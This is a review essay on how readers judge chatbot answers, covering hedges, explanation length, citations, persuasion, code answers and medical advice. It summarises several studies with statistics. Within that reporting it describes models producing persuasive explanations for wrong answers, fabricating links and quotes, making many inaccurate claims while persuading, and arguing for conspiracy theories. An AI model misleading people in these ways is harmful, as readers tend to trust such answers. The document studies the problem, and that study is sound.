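The coding is cruder than the reported decimals suggest, because it put flat statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely" in the same middle category. Some of the "unhedged" wrong answers therefore expressed slight doubt, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers were openly assertive. The two raters, both authors, agreed only moderately about wording at first, then perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring again. The error rates are also higher than most users would encounter, because many questions came from a test designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 14 referred to answer options that the model had not seen.

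### Whether finer shades of doubt would help

Readers could judge answers better by trusting "very likely" more than "possibly", even if a model used these words in its own way, as long as it used them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, giving each phrase a value for each model and task.

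The values held up fairly well within one kind of task. For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 11 points on average, but by 26 points when those sentences came from a different kind of task. Someone who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's trivia answers would be misled on other kinds of task. The values were also close together, so supposedly strong and weak phrases often went with similar levels of confidence.

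Most models' phrases kept a similar order across tasks, largely because answers without a hedge consistently sat at one end. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of the larger Qwen models, but stayed near 0.78 for a small Qwen model. For most models, then, readers learn mainly from whether an answer is hedged and little from which hedge it uses. These results concern consistency, and a model can consistently make the same mistake. The prompt also told the models to mark their uncertainty, so their wording may convey even less without that instruction.

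### How much a perfect reader could gain

Suppose a reader knows exactly how often hedged and unhedged answers are right and acts only on that. The table applies the error rates from Sadi and colleagues to 1,000 answers, with the same mix of clear and vague questions that the models answered.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 62 | 109 | 171 |
| Not hedged | 495 | 334 | 829 |
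| All answers | 557 | 443 | 1,000 |

Under the Marvin game's scoring, a reader who relied on every answer would earn 557 − 443 = 114 points, and one who relied only on unhedged answers would earn 495 − 334 = 161. A reader who always knew which answers were right would earn 557. Perfect use of the wording would therefore add 47 of the 443 points that could be gained over relying on every answer, about 11%, and the reader would still accept three quarters of the wrong answers.

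Even that gain depends on the stakes. Unhedged answers were right 60% of the time, so relying on one is worthwhile only if a mistake would do less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. For hedged answers, which were right 36% of the time, the limit is about 0.56 times. Between those limits, the reader does best to use the unhedged answers and look up the rest. Someone asking about a drug dose is far above the upper limit and needs to check the answer however it is worded. Someone settling a bet over a pub quiz may be below the lower limit and could rely on either kind of answer. A more accurate model or easier questions would shift the limits, but the range between them stays narrow as long as hedged and unhedged answers are right at such similar rates.

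## Length, explanations and citations as signs of knowledge

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge, so readers have to judge their accuracy by what else is on the screen. This usually includes a paragraph or more of reasons, some dates and figures, and perhaps a row of links. People tend to take such detail as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

Treating length as a sign of knowledge is often sensible with human writers. Someone who has read a novel can say more about it than someone who has read only the back cover, and inventing a convincing chapter takes effort. But each added claim could also be wrong. If a writer gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with one claim is fully correct 95% of the time, but an answer with ten only about 60%. Readers seem to give less weight to this added risk of error than to length as a sign of knowledge. Steyvers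 and colleagues cite research on peer review in which people found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative, even when they contained the same information. Length is weaker evidence of knowledge when the writer is a language model, because a model needs no more knowledge to write a hundred words than to write ten.

### Judging an answer from its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested this directly in a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence. People read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who rated 40 answers each. The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (called "GPT-4o" in the paper) answered trivia questions in a word or two.

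The researchers also measured how confident each model was in each answer, but readers never saw these measurements. For exam questions, they used the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations. The researchers gave the model its own answer and told it to explain it, without specifying tone or length. For a question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph on inelastic collisions and the conservation of momentum, with no sign of doubt.

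Readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained information about accuracy that readers didn't get from the text. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it.

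Readers also thought the exam answers far more likely to be right than they were. This is partly because the researchers wanted answers at every level of model confidence, which made the questions unusually hard. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with, but on only 63% of the 336 they used. A reader who knew roughly how often chatbots get trivia right would have overestimated these answers whatever their style. The larger share of wrong answers can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the AUC, which measures that ability, doesn't depend on it.

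In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, combining the three openings mentioned earlier, from "I am sure" to "I am not sure", with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave no reasons.

Readers' estimates rose with each step in certainty for all three models. They also rose from the nine-word versions to the short ones, and again from short to long. The researchers report a Bayes factor above 100 for the first step in length and 25 for the second, meaning the data are that many times more probable if a difference exists than if it doesn't. Both values are strong evidence of a difference, but they don't measure its size.

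The hundred-word physics explanations made readers more convinced than the nine-word ones did, but no better at picking out the wrong answers. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the short ones, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no real difference. In the formula for judged accuracy, length raised *b* but not *a*.

The longer explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so readers may have responded to the arguments, and the experiment can't show the effect of padding alone. The instructions also changed the content in odd ways. In one short hedged explanation of the carts question, GPT-3.5 expressed doubt about option A, which was right, and then said the answer was D.

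### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers respond to "I am not sure", so a model might help them by using the phrase only when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a model. Different readers had seen the same question with answers worded at different levels of certainty, so the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to confidence between 65% and 75%, and "sure" to anything higher.

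| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

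Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC between readers and models. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings they then scored, which slightly inflates the result. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote the default explanations to sound more or less sure, which kept the reasoning closer to constant. The gains were similar.

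However, the phrases participants saw in these experiments were unrelated to accuracy, so nobody used a model with matched wording. Someone who used a matched model for a month might learn that its hedges were reliable and gain more, or might stop noticing them. UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, announced that chatbots "can be trained" to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, but the study changed only the prompts and trained no model.

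Better judgments of the answers also didn't lead to better decisions. On the exam questions, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording did not improve their choices. A warning that an answer is probably wrong is useful only to someone who can find a better one, and these participants had little knowledge of their own.

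### Explanations of wrong answers

Models can also write convincing explanations for false answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and half were false. Given relevant Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 produced a verdict and a short explanation for each claim, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often workers judged claims correctly when GPT-3.5 was right and when it was wrong. Sixteen workers received each kind of help.

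| What workers saw with the claim | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, workers were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was only 35%, lower than that of people with no help. The 35% figure is rough because it comes from only about 70 judgments.

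Workers' judgments were 8 points more accurate with an explanation than with the passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By these figures, explanations lead to more correct judgments than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was just above that threshold, and a newer model would probably be well above it. With such a model, a reader who wants to save time is right to prefer the explanation, but will still accept most of the model's errors.

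Showing workers arguments for both sides of a claim protected them from wrong verdicts but made correct verdicts less useful, because GPT-3.5 could make a good case for either side. For a claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it ranked him third in all-time wins when arguing that the claim was true and fifth, which is correct, when arguing that it was false.

Workers with no help saw neither a verdict nor an explanation, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the Copilot experiment on hedges, did so in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed 308 Americans replies from a fictional model called Theta, which always gave a verdict. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, and Theta was wrong on half. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group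 had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (they don't). Some replies included an explanation of up to 180 words, some included three links, and some had both or neither. GPT-4o wrote the explanations when asked why the right answer, or the wrong one, was correct.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' average accuracy |
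|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers. It is low because the questions were misleading, which is also why participants agreed more with the bare wrong answers than with the bare right ones.

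Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. The increase for wrong answers is much smaller than the drop in the earlier experiment, which suggests that much of that drop came from the verdict rather than the reasons. Explanations also made participants more satisfied. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 28% of the explained answers, compared with about two thirds of the answers without explanations. When participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a seven-point scale, explanations of right and wrong answers scored almost the same, 5.52 and 5.51.

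Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other explained wrong answers. This comparison rests on only three self-contradictory explanations, and the questions they answered may have differed from the rest in other ways. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, self-contradiction was the reason in 41% of the cases in which workers recognized that an explanation was wrong.

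### Links that few readers open

Links were more useful than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. All the links were real and relevant, and most of the linked pages had accurate information. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people opened links only about a quarter of the times they could.

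When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without links. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the gap between the first two groups may overstate the benefit of reading them. Even participants who opened links accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Adding links to a bare wrong answer also raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

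Even bad citations can raise trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, in which links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or the model had made them up.

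So a citation can work as a cue without anyone reading the source. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews by Northwestern University researchers with 20 people who get news from AI tools. Participants described scanning the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. One called this a "transitive property", meaning that because CNN is trustworthy, an answer that cites CNN is trustworthy too. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common the habit is, but their accounts are consistent with the click counts in the Theta experiment.

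A cited outlet's reputation supports an answer only if the chatbot reports the outlet faithfully. If an outlet is right 95% of the time and a chatbot reports it faithfully 80% of the time, only 76% of the cited claims are both faithfully reported and correct. CJR reports that chatbots misattributed quotes and fabricated links in an experiment by Columbia's Tow Center. A familiar name beside an answer is therefore weak evidence that the outlet published the claim.

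### Dense facts and persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied detail on a larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of people who had no conversation. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence.

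Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. This link may not be causal, because the researchers assigned strategies rather than numbers of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also argue better in other ways.

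The extra claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts strategy, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That works out to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so a participant would have had about 20 seconds to check each of 25 claims.

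False claims didn't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. People apparently responded to the amount of information, and more information brought more errors. However, these experiments measured political opinions, and a person can change their mind about a policy without believing every figure they heard.

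How informative an answer seems is also a poor guide to whether it is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants rated the models that argued for a conspiracy as more informative than those that argued against one. Later corrections reversed the change in participants' beliefs.

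### When detail is worth something

Detail is a valid cue only if models produce it more readily for right answers than for wrong ones. It was not a valid cue in the Theta experiment, where GPT-4o justified wrong answers on request and readers found these explanations as good as those for right answers. Length had the same problem in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, where the model first chose an answer and then wrote as much in support of it as the instructions allowed. Contradictions are a better cue because they appeared only in explanations of wrong answers, but three quarters of those explanations had none. More capable models will probably contradict themselves less often, making this cue even rarer.

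Details in an answer help readers who check them. A reader can only believe or doubt a bare "yes" to the question about Brazil, but if the answer includes the figures, the reader can divide 213 million by 430 million. The same details are of little help to someone who has no time to check them or no access to a source.

A reader can detect errors without checking every claim. If an answer makes ten claims and three are false, checking two at random will turn up at least one false claim 53% of the time, and checking four will do so 83% of the time. Spot checks are much less effective when an answer is nearly right. If only one of the ten claims is false, two checks will find it 20% of the time, and a reader who finds nothing wrong may trust the false claim more than before.

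## Programming answers, which users can test

Programmers can test an AI answer by running the code, a check that most readers of AI answers lack. Style should therefore affect judged accuracy less in programming than in subjects such as medicine, where most people have only the text to go on.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of human programmers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Participants preferred the human answers about two thirds of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer, 77% were wrong. People often miscite the study as showing that programmers prefer ChatGPT's answers even though 77% of them are wrong.

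### Errors in 517 answers

Kabir and colleagues sampled 517 questions, balanced by popularity, age and type, and pasted each into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT had one attempt at each question, without the follow-up messages that a real user might send. Two of the researchers marked errors sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials. They counted an answer as incorrect if any statement in it was wrong, and by this standard 52% were incorrect. ChatGPT did worse on questions posted after its release (58% incorrect) than on older ones (47%).

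Of the incorrect answers, 54% misunderstood the question or a concept in it, 36% stated something false, such as a link that didn't exist, and 28% contained faulty code. Some had more than one kind of error. The answers were also longer than the human ones on average, and 77% of them included redundant or irrelevant material. This figure is unrelated to the 77% in the popular summary.

### What the other 77% means

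For the user study, Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 programmers by word of mouth, 11 of them students. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer in the same format, without being told which was which. They rated both on five-point scales and chose the one they preferred. They had 20 minutes and could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Each participant rated answers to about five questions, for a total of 56 pairs of ratings.

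Participants rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 against 3.21), more concise and more useful, and about equally comprehensive. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time.

Interpreting the 77% requires knowing how many of the ChatGPT answers in the user study were wrong. Kabir and colleagues drew eight questions at random from the 517, and ChatGPT answered five of them (62.5%) incorrectly. If participants had chosen between answers by coin toss, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they picked would have been wrong. The actual rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because participants could skip unfamiliar topics and few could have reached all eight questions.

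The published percentages also don't fit the 56 pairs.

| Result | Percentage | Smallest count that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred ChatGPT's answer | 34.82% | 39 of 112 |
| Preferred ChatGPT answers that were wrong | 77.27% | 17 of 22 |
| Wrong answers that participants failed to identify | 39.34% | 24 of 61 |

The first row amounts to 19.5 of 56, which is possible only if someone split a choice. The second implies 22 preferences for ChatGPT, which is 39% of the pairs, not 35%. The third would require at least 61 judgments of wrong answers, but participants saw only 56 ChatGPT answers, of which about 35 should have been wrong. Kabir and colleagues may have averaged each participant's percentage, which would produce such fractions, but then nobody can recover the counts from the percentages.

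Even if the figure of 17 wrong answers out of 22 is accurate, chance could explain the difference from the base rate. If correctness had no bearing on the choice, about 14 of the 22 would have been wrong, and 17 or more would be wrong about 11% of the time. If 35 of the 56 answers were wrong, participants preferred ChatGPT's wrong answer to the human one in 15 to 17 cases, a little under half of the 35. Participants therefore often preferred wrong answers, but this doesn't show that programmers like wrong answers better than right ones.

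The 39% is also uncertain. If it represents about 14 of 35 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 56%. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected ChatGPT's correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether participants were poor at detecting errors or lenient in general.

### Why the answers convinced people

In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said wrong answers had convinced them because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were complete and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Several liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured, textbook-like style, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". But ten named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, and two of the six who mentioned language style preferred the casual tone of the human answers.

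Participants gave these explanations for their mistakes after learning they had made them. The study did not vary style while keeping the content fixed, so it can't show how many of the errors participants would have caught in plainer prose.

Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of ChatGPT's and humans' answers to another 2,000 questions, using a program that counts words in preset categories. ChatGPT scored 13% higher on "clout", a measure of how confident and influential language sounds, and 21% higher on analytical language. It used 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 4% fewer words of certainty, such as "always", though the latter difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's confident tone therefore came mostly from hedging less, rather than from claiming certainty. The plain statements that players relied on in the trivia games also lacked hedges. Human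 answers warned about the risks of a solution more often than ChatGPT's did.

Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between how well participants said they knew a topic and whether they overlooked a wrong answer. But with only about 35 relevant judgments, the test could easily have missed a substantial benefit of expertise. If half of those judgments came from people who knew the topic, the two groups' rates of overlooking wrong answers would have had to differ by roughly 45 percentage points for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

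### What running the code catches

A test's result depends on the code, not on the explanation that comes with it. In the formula for judged accuracy, testing raises *a*, which is how much correctness changes the reader's estimate. Even if *b* stays the same, a confident explanation can't make up for code that has just failed.

All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, but they still missed many errors. Kabir and colleagues noticed that participants often missed errors when checking took effort, such as setting up the code in a development environment or reading long documentation. Participants also had only 20 minutes for about five questions, or about four minutes each to read the question and two answers, test them and fill in the ratings.

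Participants were also judging answers to other people's problems, which probably made testing less effective than it is in ordinary use. One person had asked on Stack Overflow why a web page didn't show its file-upload option, and ChatGPT answered with advice on file paths. That person would have tried the advice and seen that the option was still missing, but a participant would have had to rebuild the page first.

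In Liu, Tang and colleagues' *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023), 44 students wrote or repaired code using either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow, and the researchers scored the code mainly by whether it worked. The ChatGPT group did better on algorithms (38.7 points out of 100 against 5.0) and on using a library (56.2 against 27.4), but worse on debugging (65.9 against 84.2). The researchers matched the groups by ability instead of assigning people at random, and a few tasks can't represent all programming. Still, the scores suggest that preferring a source that is often wrong can be reasonable when users can test its answers and discard those that fail.

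Running code helps much less in other cases. Some answers contain no code to run. When someone asked about the difference between three kinds of access control in Java, ChatGPT explained general concepts at length but never addressed the difference. Even faulty code often runs. Of the code errors that Kabir and colleagues found, 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once, and 48% were logic errors, which may show up only for certain inputs. A function that is wrong for 5% of inputs will pass three random tests 86% of the time.

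Looking at the output is an unreliable substitute for testing. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), some studies report that people catch errors by inspecting their data by eye, while others report that doing so makes them overconfident in incorrect results.

Security flaws are even harder to spot, because insecure code can do everything its user wanted. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers used less of the insecure code in doctored ChatGPT answers when they received security prompts and guidelines. Telling people what to look for may therefore help them catch flaws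 that don't stop a program from working.

### Later studies of developers' judgment

The most direct recent evidence comes from *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code changes. Some of the changes were wrong, and the experimenters varied the code's complexity and whether the label named a human or an AI as its author. Rahman and colleagues report that developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex, and that the label made no statistically supported difference.

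If ease of reading were the main influence, harder code should have seemed less likely to be right, but the opposite happened. A more likely explanation is that complex code takes more effort to check, and people who give up on checking tend to accept the change. On review platforms such as GitHub, a reviewer can accept a suggested change with a single click.

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people database queries that ran but returned the wrong results. Participants could run queries against a database, and in most tasks they could also use ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5). They finished 32 of the 43 tasks in which they had ChatGPT, but 9 of the 32 solutions were wrong, even though participants could test them. Most participants ran their new query and looked at whether the output seemed right, but only three checked individual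 rows against the requirements.

ChatGPT may not have caused these mistakes. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same queries, it debugged them with 90% to 100% accuracy. Participants often asked ChatGPT only for an explanation or a hint, and more than half of their prompts about a query left out both the task requirements and the database's structure. The experiment shows that people can test a query and still submit a wrong one, but it doesn't show how often they accept a model's errors.

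*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of explanations by showing 34 people with programming experience nine proposed code changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it.

| GPT-4o's recommendation came with | Average trust (out of 5) | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
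| No reasons | 3.41 | 67% |
| A list of reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons and detailed notes on the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the most detailed version most but followed the middle version most often. The researchers suggest that detailed notes gave people more to disagree with, and every participant who questioned GPT-4o's reasoning had seen them. However, the gap between 89% and 77% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a programming mistake made some pairings of tasks and versions more common than others. Every recommendation also matched the project's actual decision, so the experiment can't show whether detail helps people reject bad advice.

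These experiments show that developers accept wrong code under realistic conditions. But none of them kept the code fixed while varying how confidently an answer described it, so they don't show how much of this comes from the tone of the explanation.

Developers say they are careful with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) than in human-written ones. When some doubt remained, 44% said they would withhold approval from an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. The junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they trusted AI code only after reviewing it. But nearly all of them also said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that this had happened to them, which is a reason not to take such accounts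 at face value.

### How much the models have improved

The 52% error rate describes GPT-3.5 and is badly out of date. Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a random 21 of the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If that rate held for all the wrong answers, and GPT-4 made no new mistakes, the share of incorrect answers would fall from 52% to about 37%.

GPT-5.4's scores of 90% to 100% on the database queries, which the researchers chose to be hard even for experts, suggest a much larger improvement since then. But the figures aren't directly comparable. Sullivan and colleagues tested only four queries and counted a repair as correct if it returned the right rows, while Kabir and colleagues used hundreds of varied questions and counted a single false sentence in an explanation as an error.

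Better models reduce the number of wrong answers users accept, even if users become less careful. At GPT-3.5's error rate, a programmer who misses 39% of wrong answers would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, a programmer who checks nothing would accept five. But people also ask newer models to write far more code, and Rahman and colleagues cite research in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. At a 5% error rate, a team that accepts 400 unchecked answers instead of 100 would accept 20 wrong ones.

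## Medical answers, which laypeople cannot test

Patients can't test a medical answer the way programmers can test code. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. Following its advice, he switched to sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had written. Most errors are probably even harder to trace. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, that person may never connect a late diagnosis with the answer.

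In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, reports a much-cited experiment on how laypeople judge AI medical answers. NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The preprint's full title adds that people view AI answers "to be as valid as doctors", but the figures below, from the preprint and its supplement, support a weaker claim.

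### How physicians graded GPT-3

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions and their doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply to patients. The questions covered six areas equally, including symptoms, medication and surgery. GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, wrote one answer to each. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". They knew that AI had written the answers.

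A "yes" counted 3 points, a "maybe" 2 and a "no" 1. Shekar and colleagues classed an answer as high accuracy if its four marks totaled at least 10 out of 12, and as low accuracy otherwise. They classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy.

For the experiments with laypeople, the researchers selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers. They recruited 100 people online for each of three experiments and showed each person ten questions with one answer each. Participants imagined they were the patient.

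### What readers thought of the answers

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about what random guessing would give. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without any information about the source. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

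| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a valid response | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Understood the response | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

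High-accuracy AI answers scored higher than doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, and the differences were statistically significant. Low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from either group on these measures. Readers understood both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors' answers. The last three rows show no significant differences.

The preprint's abstract also reports that people had a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. But the physicians never rated how harmful an answer was or whether the patient needed care, and the participants only said what they would do in an imagined situation.

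In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people, before they read anything, that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned this label at random, so it was often false. The table shows average trust.

| Answer actually written by | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
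| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctor | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

The "doctor" label significantly raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers compared with either of the other labels, but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues infer that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. The evidence for this is weak because they did not test whether the label's effect differed between the two kinds of answer, and only about 33 people saw each label. They also ran 24 tests of the labels (eight questions for each kind of answer). Two were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. It is safer to conclude that the "doctor" label adds a little trust. It made no reliable difference to whether people judged an answer valid or said they would follow it.

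### Were the low-accuracy answers wrong?

The physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that is open to debate or depends heavily on the situation. An answer with three "maybes" and one "yes" scored 9 and counted as low accuracy, although no physician had found an inaccurate statement in it. An answer that two physicians accepted, one doubted and one rejected also scored 9. The low-accuracy category therefore ranges from plain errors to reasonable answers that left out a qualification.

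A follow-up with physicians casts more doubt on the category. Three of the original four physicians then rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing which were which. Every answer got three ratings in each condition, so its total in each could range from 3 to 9. The "strength" row shows how definite the answer's claim was.

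| | AI, source hidden | Doctors, source hidden | AI, source shown | Doctors, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.11 | 8.24 | 7.00 | 8.12 |
| Completeness | 7.23 | 7.43 | 6.29 | 7.29 |
| Strength | 7.65 | 7.73 | 7.13 | 7.60 |

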